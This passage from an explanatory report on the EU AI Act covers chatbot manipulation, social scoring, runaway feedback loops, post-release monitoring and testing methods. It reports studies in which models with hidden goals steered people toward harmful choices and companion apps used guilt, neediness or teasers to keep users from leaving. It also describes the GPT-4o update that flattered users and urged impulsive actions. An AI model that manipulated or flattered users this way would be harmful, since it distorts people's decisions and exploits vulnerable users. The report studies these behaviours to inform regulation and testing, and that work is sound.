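In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested the effect of such instructions on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They used the company's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some then read cards with one-sided arguments, while others discussed the choice with the model, which had hidden instructions to push them in one direction. One version of the prompt told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals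 to guilt or fear and false urgency. Another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent information.

The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations. When the model had explicit instructions to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or agreed to sign a petition, and both had more effect than the cards. In the financial task, explicit instructions had a clear advantage on one of four measures. In the health task, the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

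In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that giving a chatbot a hidden goal can be enough to steer people towards harmful choices. They gave 233 people hypothetical choices about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people talked to a neutral chatbot, some to one with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and some to one that also had a list of psychological tactics. In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42.3% with the hidden goal and 41.5% with the goal and tactics. For purchases, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative chatbot and much lower with the neutral one, for which the paper gives two figures, 28.3% and 35.8%.

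About 86% of participants still found the chatbot helpful when it had only a hidden goal, so a deployer that monitors its chatbot through satisfaction surveys would probably miss the problem.

These results make it risky to judge a deployment by its prompt alone. An instruction to increase loan applications doesn't mention manipulation, but the model may still use manipulative methods. An authority would still have to find a forbidden technique in the conversations. In the DeepMind experiment, when the model was given only a goal, more than 90% of its replies contained none of the eight techniques the researchers looked for, and one-sided but honest arguments can also change people's minds. Neither experiment exposed anyone to significant harm, because doing so would have been unethical, so their evidence about influence covers only part of the legal test.

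### Personas

A prompt often gives the chatbot a name, a personality and a relationship to the user. This makes some kinds of pressure possible. For example, a virtual girlfriend can claim to be heartbroken when the user closes the app, which would sound absurd coming from a budgeting tool. About half of the users of Replika, a companion app, have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier study described in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

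*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a user says goodbye, which signals to the app that it is about to lose the user's attention. Users said goodbye in between 11% and 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer ones.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps and classified the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies and is excluded from the average.

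To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time in the chat afterwards (seconds) | Average number of messages afterwards |
|---|---|---|
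| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Role-played restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, seems to come from the number of messages. The time people stayed rose at most about sixfold, or by about 82 seconds.

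The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while the more forceful replies made them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on a long relationship. But people may become less curious when they recognise an attempt to manipulate them, according to a 2026 summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*.

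When the researchers showed the replies to another 1,137 people, restraint and neediness made them more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it, but the hint did not. A company that chose its replies by tracking cancellations might therefore drop the two cruder tactics and keep the hint, which was the most effective.

It is hard to tell from the audit who caused the manipulation. The companies' prompts may encourage it, the underlying models may have learned it in training, and on some apps users create the characters themselves. Flourish's result suggests that companion apps can avoid manipulation, but one app isn't enough to show which design choice prevented it.

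An extra minute and a half in a chat is not significant harm, so most of these farewells would not break Article 5(1)(a). An authority would have a stronger case if the same replies kept a dependent user awake night after night, since harm can accumulate. The experiment provides little evidence about such users, because its participants had only just met the chatbot. In paragraph 116, the European Commission gives an example much closer to these apps, in which a system simulates human emotions, manipulates how long children stay, and fosters an unhealthy attachment to it. Such a system can fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities if it is likely to cause serious psychological harm.

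### Personal data and timing

A system with access to personal data can tailor its approach to each person. Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive this makes it. Akbulut and colleagues contrast two studies. In one, messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. In the other, the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation had only small effects.

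A deployer's choice of whom to approach may do more harm than its choice of words. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful purchase. Unemployed people seemed more likely to switch too, but that difference could have been due to chance. Article 5(1)(b) can cover unemployment as a specific economic situation, but it doesn't cover low self-esteem on its own.

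The example of predatory loans in paragraph 110 of the Guidelines concerns how a lender chooses whom to approach. Software that selects an audience by postcode is an ordinary advertising tool, which a supermarket might use to announce a new branch. A lender that uses it to send ruinous offers to poor districts, where desperate people are likely to accept them, exploits their economic situation. This can happen without the lender entering "poor" as a criterion, because a system told to find people who are likely to apply might select the same postcodes. Once the lender noticed this, it could hardly claim that the result was still accidental.

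Using the same kind of data to help people is lawful. The European Commission accepts that a bank may consider a customer's age or economic situation when designing loans to protect and support vulnerable customers, provided it follows financial, consumer, data protection and equality law. But the Commission's examples of harm to vulnerable groups include insurers using AI to charge people on lower incomes more for the same cover.

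A deployer with data about people's moods can choose when to target them as well as whom to target. A company may openly use software that analyses customers' voices to handle complaints better. If it secretly uses the software to time expensive offers, the Commission considers that manipulation (paragraph 129). The software can be the same in both cases, but the purpose and the concealment differ. A gambling company that secretly timed offers for when its customers sounded desperate would come much closer to the ban than a shop that overcharged for one purchase, because the gambling company's customers could be seriously harmed.

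The Commission accepts a music service that infers listeners' moods to recommend songs, as long as it avoids recommending too many depressing ones. But a call centre that extended its voice analysis from customers to staff would fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, which applies even if no one is harmed.

### When a dark pattern falls under Article 5

Deceptive interface designs existed long before chatbots. The Digital Services Act forbids them on online platforms without requiring an authority to prove serious harm. In paragraph 139, the European Commission says they also count as manipulative or deceptive techniques under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act when they are likely to cause significant harm.

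That leaves three main differences between the two laws. Article 5 applies only if an AI system deploys the technique, so it doesn't cover a cancel button that a designer has permanently hidden in pale grey text. The harm and the ban's other conditions must also be present, but Article 5 isn't limited to online platforms. The invented cases below show what each law can cover.

| Design | Digital Services Act | Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act |
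|---|---|---|
| An online marketplace always hides the option to decline a paid extra | Probably broken | Not broken, because no AI system deploys the technique |
| The marketplace uses AI to show each visitor the false deadline most likely to work, for ordinary household goods | Probably broken | Probably not broken, because serious harm is unlikely |
| A standalone investment chatbot invents deadlines and steers customers with heavy losses away from the button to withdraw their savings | Probably does not apply, because the app is not an online platform | Probably broken, if customers are likely to lose much of their savings |

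If the investment chatbot were part of an online platform, its deployer could break both laws. The Commission expects authorities to be able to enforce each law, because the two protect different interests. Consumer law could apply in all three cases.

The farewells in the companion apps are hard to place in this division. They hinder users from leaving, but they consist of conversation, and it is debatable whether a chatbot's replies are part of an "interface". That question doesn't arise for a companion app that isn't an online platform, and an authority would have to rely on Article 5 or consumer law.

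### Scores in a new context

A scoring system can also become unlawful without any change to the software. The Commission accepts that an online shop may use scores to give faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods. But the shop might then sell those scores to a letting agency that rejects applicants with low ones. How often someone returns goods has no apparent connection with how well they will look after a flat, so the agency would be treating people unfavourably in an unrelated context.

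The European Commission considers it irrelevant that another company produced the score (paragraph 162). The agency might have a better argument if it had bought only a list of numbers, because it could deny using an AI system. The Commission's broad definition of use counts against this argument, since it includes building a system into one's own processes, but the Guidelines don't discuss a buyer that never operates the software. The shop would also risk breaching the ban if it marketed the system to landlords, because the ban covers systems intended to produce such results.

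Combining databases raises the same problem. A city library has to know which books are overdue, and the tax office has to know who pays late. Neither record is social scoring, but if the city links them to rate residents' trustworthiness, it uses both outside the contexts in which officials collected them. The Commission notes that data on social behaviour usually come from many separate sources, and it calls surveillance that combines them "dataveillance". It adds that using data from unrelated contexts mostly goes against people's reasonable expectations.

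Some combinations of data are lawful. A benefits agency may compare declared income with tax records because both are clearly relevant to the claim, and a company may combine a customer's transactions and past history to detect financial fraud. Each additional source needs its own justification, so connecting another database can turn a lawful system into a banned one.

The ban on social scoring normally doesn't cover ratings of companies or schools. But the Commission considers that the ban may apply if a school's rating combines assessments of its students' behaviour and then directly affects those students.

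### Staff who defer to the score

The ban on social scoring can apply even when an employee makes the final decision, if the AI output plays a sufficiently important role (paragraph 161). Many organisations have an employee decide as a safeguard, but the Commission doesn't explain how to measure the role of the AI output.

One way to check how much caseworkers rely on a risk score is to compare similar cases. Suppose they receive 1,000 benefit claims with a high score and 1,000 with a low one, and the files are otherwise alike. If they investigate 900 of the first group and 100 of the second, they are mostly following the score, even if they sign each decision carefully. If they investigate 520 and 480, the score has little effect. An organisation could test this by hiding the score from caseworkers in a random sample of claims and checking how their decisions change.

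Counting how often staff overrule the system is less informative, because they might agree with it 95% of the time either because they defer to it or because it is usually right. Screen design can also influence their judgment. A caseworker who sees a red "high risk" label before opening a file may read an ordinary gap in the paperwork as a sign of fraud.

Sometimes a score affects a person before any employee gets involved. An extra fraud inspection already counts as unfavourable treatment. If the system alone decides who gets one, an inspector who later clears someone corrects the outcome, but the person has still had to go through the inspection.

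Giving staff more independence doesn't always make a system fairer. In the Dutch student grant checks, officials chose which cases to take from the list of high-risk students, and their choices increased the disparity between groups. An organisation that wants to show it has a real safeguard would need to examine both the risk score and what its staff do with it.

### One chatbot, three deployments

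Suppose a lender puts a general-purpose chatbot on its website to answer questions about an expensive short-term loan. The three deployments below use the same model and offer the same loan.

| | Explaining the loan | Pushing the loan | Pushing the loan to people in debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | State the full cost and answer questions | Increase applications, hide this goal, and delay customers who want to leave | Unchanged |
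| Persona | A plain assistant | "Emma", an adviser who claims to worry about the customer | Unchanged |
| Customers | Anyone who asks | People who can comfortably afford the repayments | People who have already missed payments on other debts |
| Likely harm | Costs the customer knowingly accepted | Some unnecessary interest | Serious, lasting debt |
| Result under Article 5 | Lawful | Doubtful | Probably banned |

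Between the first deployment and the second, the lender changes its instructions and adds a persona, Emma, to carry them out. Emma's worry is invented to get people to borrow, and this hidden goal is what probably makes the technique manipulative or deceptive. The harm is less certain, because an authority would have to decide whether the extra interest was significant for the people who paid it. The authority might also find consumer law easier to apply.

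The third deployment uses the same prompt as the second, but the lender contacts people in debt. Their debts can bring the case under Article 5(1)(b), so an authority wouldn't need to prove that Emma appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. It would still have to show that Emma exploited the customers' situation and changed their behaviour. Being in debt isn't enough to show exploitation. If someone with debts asked the plain assistant about the loan and received an accurate answer, the lender would not have exploited them.

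It wouldn't help the lender to say that the model provider's terms of use forbid manipulation. The lender might also argue that these customers would have borrowed anyway, which could help its case. An authority could test that claim by comparing similar debtors who had talked to different versions of the chatbot. If 10 out of 100 applied after talking to the plain assistant and 30 out of 100 after talking to Emma, Emma probably led about 20 more people in every 100 to apply.

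## After release: updates, feedback loops and monitoring

The lender chose each change to its chatbot, but an AI system can also change after release in ways nobody chose. A provider's update may have side effects, a system may learn from data that its own outputs have shaped, and people may start using it for something new. Any of these can cause a system that was lawful at launch to fall under the prohibitions in Article 5.

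### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

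The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering reply 3 points higher. If ratings count for 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores 1 point higher overall (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). If they count for 50%, the flattering reply scores half a point higher, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI did not publish its weights.

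The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What OpenAI saw | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good results | None of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, which flattery can improve |
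| Safety tests | No result given for this update | They looked mostly for direct harm caused by malicious users |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style |

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good figures and a few experts' unease, and it later said that following the figures was "the wrong call".

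The company monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version before release, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

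These measures address the failures the company described. The company also promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, but it is less clear that this would help. As the thirty-day engagement goal showed, a measure taken over a longer period can reward attachment as well as real help, and a dependent user may be very satisfied.

The ban on harmful manipulation already applied when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI's accounts don't show that the update seriously harmed anyone, and the company's quick reversal would count in its favour. But OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it would have struggled to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. A provider that saw the same signs and kept such an update because usage had risen would have a much weaker defence.

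### Long conversations and new uses

One of the biggest lessons OpenAI drew was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. Slightly too much encouragement from a model may do little damage when people ask about spreadsheets, but more when they ask whether to stop taking their medication.

In its first account, the company also blames the update on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither account includes measurements of users over weeks or months, so they can't show whether flattery led to emotional dependence. The companion-app experiment on farewells can't show this either, because each person used the chatbot for at most 25 minutes.

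Short tests are still likely to miss problems that appear in long conversations. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of endorsing a user's harmful idea in each reply. The chance that it does so at least once is about 10% over five replies and about 64% over fifty. This calculation treats the replies as independent, but in a real conversation each reply depends on what came before, so the risk could grow faster or more slowly.

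OpenAI found that a chatbot's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad increase. If a chatbot remembers months of them, two people using the same version may get very different replies, and a tester with a new account may see neither.

A change in who uses a system can also change how the law applies to it. Suppose a companion app designed for adults becomes popular with fourteen-year-olds. The way it interacts with users may now exploit a vulnerability due to age, which Article 5(1)(b) covers, even though the provider has changed nothing. Changes in circumstances can affect scoring systems too. In a recession, for example, many honest benefit claimants may fall behind on their bills, and a model that learned to associate late payment with fraud would start to flag them as possible fraudsters.

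### How checks shape the next year's data

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. This can preserve an error like the one in the earlier fraud example. Groups A and B each had 10,000 claimants, 5% of whom committed fraud, but inspectors found 50 frauds in A and 150 in B because they had checked 1,000 people in A and 3,000 in B.

Suppose the agency now has 4,000 checks a year and divides them in proportion to the fraud it recorded the year before. Because it recorded three times as much fraud in B, it again assigns 1,000 checks to A and 3,000 to B. It finds 50 frauds in A and 150 in B, so it repeats the split the following year. The table compares this rule with two others.

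| How the agency divides its checks | Checks in A | Checks in B | Frauds found in A | Frauds found in B | Honest people checked in A | Honest people checked in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded fraud, every year | 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 | 150 | 10% | 30% |
| All in the group with the higher score | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 200 | 0% | 40% |
| Equally | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 20% |

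If every check goes to B, the agency stops collecting evidence about A, so it can never learn from its records that A has just as much fraud. The agency finds 200 frauds in total under every rule, so if it looked only at its overall success rate, it would see 5% each time and not notice the problem.

Small real differences can grow under the proportional rule. If the agency uses only the previous year's records, the ratio of checks changes as follows:

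next year's ratio (B to A) = this year's ratio × (fraud rate in B ÷ fraud rate in A)

When the rates are equal, the last term is 1 and the ratio stays the same. If the rate is 5.5% in B and 5% in A, the ratio grows by 10% each year. An agency that began with 2,000 checks in each group would make about 2,890 in B and 1,110 in A after ten years, and about 3,660 in B and 340 in A after twenty-five.

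### A mathematical model of police patrols

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed the same problem in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. They modelled it with an urn of red and black balls. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines which of two areas an officer visits. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime.

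When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and chance in the early draws, so it does not reflect the equal crime rates. When the rates differ even slightly, for example 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the share of visits to the area with more crime approaches 100%.

The researchers then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using past police records and estimates of drug use. If patrols had matched the estimated drug crime, 56.7% would have gone to one area and the rest to the other. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent every patrol to the first area. Adding crimes that residents reported brought the split closer to the right one but didn't fully correct it.

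Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes that police discover. If police make 90% of their visits to one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the fraud example, the agency would keep a quarter of the 150 frauds found in B and three quarters of the 50 found in A. That leaves an average of 37.5 in each group, so the agency would divide the next year's checks equally.

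Ensign and colleagues also filtered the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing program, in this way. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the program's predictions fluctuated around the correct split, although they remained noisy. The method doesn't require access to the program's internal workings, which could help a deployer that buys its software.

The remedy assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more thoroughly in one area, the filtered records will still exaggerate crime there. The remedy also cannot recover information about a group that nobody checks.

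### The Fundamental Rights Agency's simulation

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises the EU and its member states, later tested more of these conditions on artificial data. The first simulation in FRA's *Bias in algorithms* (2022) had two districts with equal crime, but 20% of patrols started in one and 80% in the other. When the police divided patrols in proportion to past records, the split stayed at 20 to 80. When a simple learning model called naive Bayes made the predictions, one district received all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

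This happened even when the two districts started with equal crime and equal patrols. In five of ten such runs, the learning model ended up sending every patrol to the first district, and in the other five it sent them all to the second. Some runs took 75 weeks to reach that point, and one took more than 400. The model had amplified random variation as if it were a real difference between the districts.

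FRA also varied how often residents reported crime and how visible the crime was. Equal reporting in both districts made runaway loops less likely. But if people in one district reported crime more than twice as often as those in the other, and true crime was nearly equal, the district with less crime could receive most of the patrols. The same could happen where crime was rarer but easier to see, as with street drug dealing compared with business fraud.

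A second simulation had 25 neighbourhoods and a model based, like PredPol, on the assumption that crime follows earlier crime, much as aftershocks follow an earthquake. The true crime rate was the same everywhere, but the historical data showed rates 50% higher in five neighbourhoods than in the others. After a simulated year, the model predicted even more crime in those five and less elsewhere. It also exaggerated crime in the neighbourhoods with the highest rates when the historical data were accurate, so cleaning the data before release would not have been enough.

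Limiting extreme predictions helped somewhat, and FRA recommends combining several measures. It also stresses that the simulations were fully automated, whereas real police officers can question a prediction. The simulations are therefore good evidence of how feedback loops form, but they don't show how many police forces have such loops.

The agency concludes more generally that there should be a source of fresh data that the model's predictions have not influenced. A lender, for example, only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so it never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. The fraud agency could get such data from random checks, but it would need enough of them. If it reserved 200 random checks a year for each group, it would expect to find 10 frauds in each, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. Five years of checks would give a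 much more precise estimate of each group's fraud rate.

A chatbot that learns from user ratings may develop a similar loop. Suppose half its users like agreement and half like candour, and an update makes it more agreeable. If a fifth of those who like candour leave each year and the others stay, those who like agreement will make up 56% of users after one year and 61% after two. The ratings would then seem to show that the update was right.

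### The monitoring duties and their dates

The AI Act has three main rules on these problems, all of them for high-risk systems.

Article 15 requires providers to develop systems that continue to learn after release in a way that eliminates, or reduces as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops. These rules clearly cover a model that updates itself every night. It is less clear whether a model that its provider retrains once a year "continues to learn", although the loop in the fraud example would work the same way.

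Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how an AI system performs throughout its life, known as post-market monitoring, and to base this on a written plan. The European Commission was going to prescribe a template for the plan, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

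Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can qualify. Deadlines range from two to fifteen days depending on the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). Some providers will report to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, including companies whose high-risk system runs on their own general-purpose model.

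The start dates are partly in dispute. The European Union postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 15 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. But the amendment doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different part and would normally have applied since 2 August 2026.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, therefore treats both articles as already in force for many regulated products. But Latvijas Banka gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports. Its reading seems more workable, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until then. Article 111(2) also supports this reading, because it exempts systems released before the postponed dates if their design has not changed.

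This exemption could matter for feedback loops. A system released in November 2027 might learn from its own effects, so that its behaviour changes a lot while its design stays the same. Its provider could argue that the monitoring duties never apply to it, at least if the system isn't meant for public authorities.

The European Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025 to help detect risks early (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*), but it had not issued the final version by the summer of 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

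A new provision, Article 4a, already allows providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. It specifically mentions cases in which outputs influence later inputs. Strict safeguards apply, and providers and deployers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. For systems that are not high-risk, the article permits checks for bias but does not require them.

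### The gap for consumer chatbots

An ordinary chatbot or text-based companion app is usually not high-risk, so Articles 15, 72 and 73 don't cover it. Its provider has no general duty under the Act to keep a monitoring plan or report serious harm to a user. A companion app that recognised emotions from users' voices could be high-risk, even if users became less dependent on it than on a text-only one.

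Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and this duty may cover some problems in chatbots built on those models. A small company that builds a companion app on somebody else's model doesn't have this duty.

Article 5 still applies to all of these products. A provider whose chatbot begins to manipulate users in a seriously harmful way may break the ban even though no rule required it to watch for this. The non-binding Guidelines recommend continued monitoring. But in practice, a provider that never monitors its product will find it hard to show that it took suitable precautions.

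Under the bans on sexual imagery, providers' safeguards must also correct observed or reported misuse. The ban on manipulation has no comparable wording, so a provider's duty to act on complaints has to come from the Commission's interpretation.

### Signals that a system has changed

FRA recommends assessing algorithms that affect decisions about people before deployment and regularly afterwards. The GPT-4o episode and the simulations suggest some signals to look for, and some figures that could look reassuring while hiding a problem.

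| Signal | Possible problem | Figure that could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| A new version endorses more false or harmful statements than the last one | Sycophancy | More thumbs-up ratings |
| A few users have ever longer sessions and repeatedly fail to leave | Emotional dependence | Average session length |
| Random checks find similar rates of fraud in groups that the system selects at very different rates | A feedback loop | The overall success rate |
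| One group receives almost no checks | The system has stopped learning about that group | Few recorded frauds in the group |
| Children or people in crisis start using the product | A use nobody tested | Unchanged results on the original tests |

Monitoring should not rely on numbers alone. Some of OpenAI's testers noticed a problem that did not show up in its figures, and users' complaints can reveal such problems after release.

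### Reversal, retraining and removing data

The quickest fix is usually to change a chatbot's instructions or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did. Restoring a version works when it was sound and the provider has kept it, but not for a long-running feedback loop, because the old model may have learned from the same skewed records.

Retraining can help if the provider also changes the data. The fraud agency would have to correct its records as described earlier and make random checks in any group it had stopped checking. Retraining only on the latest records would repeat the error.

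Providers may also try machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. Exact methods produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen those data. Approximate methods only come close to this, but usually take less computation than retraining from scratch. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, see unlearning as a possible way to reduce bias and other risks under the Act, but warn that many legal and technical questions remain open.

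Finding all the data responsible is difficult. Marino and colleagues report that removing only some mislabelled examples has improved accuracy in some studies, while others suggest that it can backfire. Unlearning can also make a model less accurate or expose private information. If a chatbot is manipulative, developers may be unable to identify which records to remove, because the behaviour may have come from millions of conversations and ratings.

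In the fraud example, the harmful records are easy to identify. They belong to the 16,000 people whom the agency labelled honest without checking. But they make up 80% of the data, so it would be simpler to train a new model on the other 4,000 records. If the agency had checked only people from B, the remaining records would include nobody from A, and no method of forgetting could supply the missing evidence about A.

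Correcting the model also leaves its earlier effects in place. Restoring the old GPT-4o could not undo decisions people had made on the flattering version's advice, and ending DUO's risk-based checks did not by itself refund students.

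## Testing a system for manipulation and discrimination

A provider that finds a problem after release can't take back decisions people have already made, so it has good reason to look earlier. To test for manipulation, it can examine what a model writes or measure how the model affects people. To test for discrimination, it can compare how a system treats different groups, but the result may depend on which metric it picks.

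### Benchmarks and graded conversations

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, compiled 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour:

- favouring the developer's own products;
- posing as a friend to keep the user;
- flattering users or reinforcing their opinions;
- claiming human qualities;
- producing harmful content;
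- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it, which they call "sneaking".

Fourteen models answered the prompts, and three AI graders assessed every answer. On average, the models showed the behaviour being tested for in 48% of answers. Sneaking was the most common behaviour (79%) and sycophancy the least common (13%). Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

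The method has limits that also affect newer benchmarks. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Each model gave a single answer to each prompt, which can't reveal pressure that builds up over a long conversation. The researchers also couldn't test the private system prompts that companies add to their products. One of the three graders, a Google Gemini model, rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two did. Some of the six behaviours also have little to do with Article 5. For example, a model that writes a misleading story at a user's request may do harm, but it isn't manipulating that user.

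Grading whole conversations is more realistic. In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, Akbulut and colleagues had an AI model search every reply about public policy for eight manipulative techniques. They checked the model's judgements against more than 5,000 human judgements. They also ran the test with simulated users and found more manipulation than with real people. A provider that tests only on simulated users may therefore get a misleading rate of manipulation.

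Counting how often a model uses manipulative techniques is a poor way to predict their effect. People were less likely to change their minds in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned other people. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, they suggest that a model that uses these techniques less often isn't necessarily less influential.

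### A trial of material distortion

The ban on harmful manipulation applies only if a technique materially distorts people's behaviour, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Researchers need a control group to find out what people would otherwise have done. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a test environment that plants manipulative suggestions at fixed points in a live conversation and asks the user to make a choice after each one, so that researchers can connect a technique with a decision. Because an AI model generates the conversation, the researchers also have to check that each planned manipulation occurred.

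Suppose an authority suspects that an investment chatbot pushes people into a risky fund by inventing deadlines. It could commission the following trial with 2,000 adults who resemble the chatbot's customers:

1. Give everyone £20 to invest and the same facts about a safe fund and a risky one.
2. Assign half of them at random to the chatbot as sold, and half to an identical chatbot that doesn't invent deadlines.
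3. Record which fund each person chooses, and ask them to state its main risks and fees.
4. Tell everyone which deadlines were false, and let them choose again.

If 150 of 1,000 people choose the risky fund with the deadlines and 100 of 1,000 without them, the effect is:

15% − 10% = 5 percentage points

With groups of this size, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The deadlines probably led about 50 people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, although nobody can tell which of the 150 they were.

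The other steps help show whether the deadlines impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. If people who saw the deadlines understood the fund less well, or changed their minds when they learned the truth, the case for material distortion would be stronger.

The control group determines which effect an experiment measures. In the DeepMind experiment, the control group read cards with one-sided arguments, so comparing it with the other groups measures the overall effect of talking to the chatbot. To measure the effect of a single technique, researchers have to compare two chatbots that differ only in that technique.

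A provider also can't assume that a good result for one country or subject holds for another. Akbulut and colleagues found that the effects in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American results were usually similar. They also found that the model was most effective on financial questions and least effective on health.

Averages can hide effects on a small group. If 5% of the participants are in serious debt, each half of the trial includes only about 50 of them, and the margin of error for this group rises to about 13 points. To learn whether the chatbot exploits people in debt, the authority would have to recruit many more of them.

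### Why trials can't settle the question of serious harm

No ethical trial would let a chatbot persuade people to hand over their savings or encourage them to stop taking medication. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured something milder than the significant harm needed for the AI Act's ban on manipulation to apply. Participants in the invented trial can lose at most £20.

Rare harm is also easy to miss. If none of 1,000 participants comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 people in an app with a million users. Many trials should exclude people in crisis, but they will then miss even more of this harm.

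However, an authority only needs to show that significant harm is reasonably likely, not that it occurred during the trial. It could use the trial to show that the deadlines lead people to buy the fund, and the fund's records to show how much buyers usually lose. This works less well for emotional dependence, where there may be no such records.

For a product already on sale, a provider could remove a technique it has doubts about for a random half of its users and follow both groups for several months. This exposes nobody to more of the technique than before. But if the provider already has good evidence of serious harm, it should remove the technique for everyone.

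### AI against debaters and canvassers

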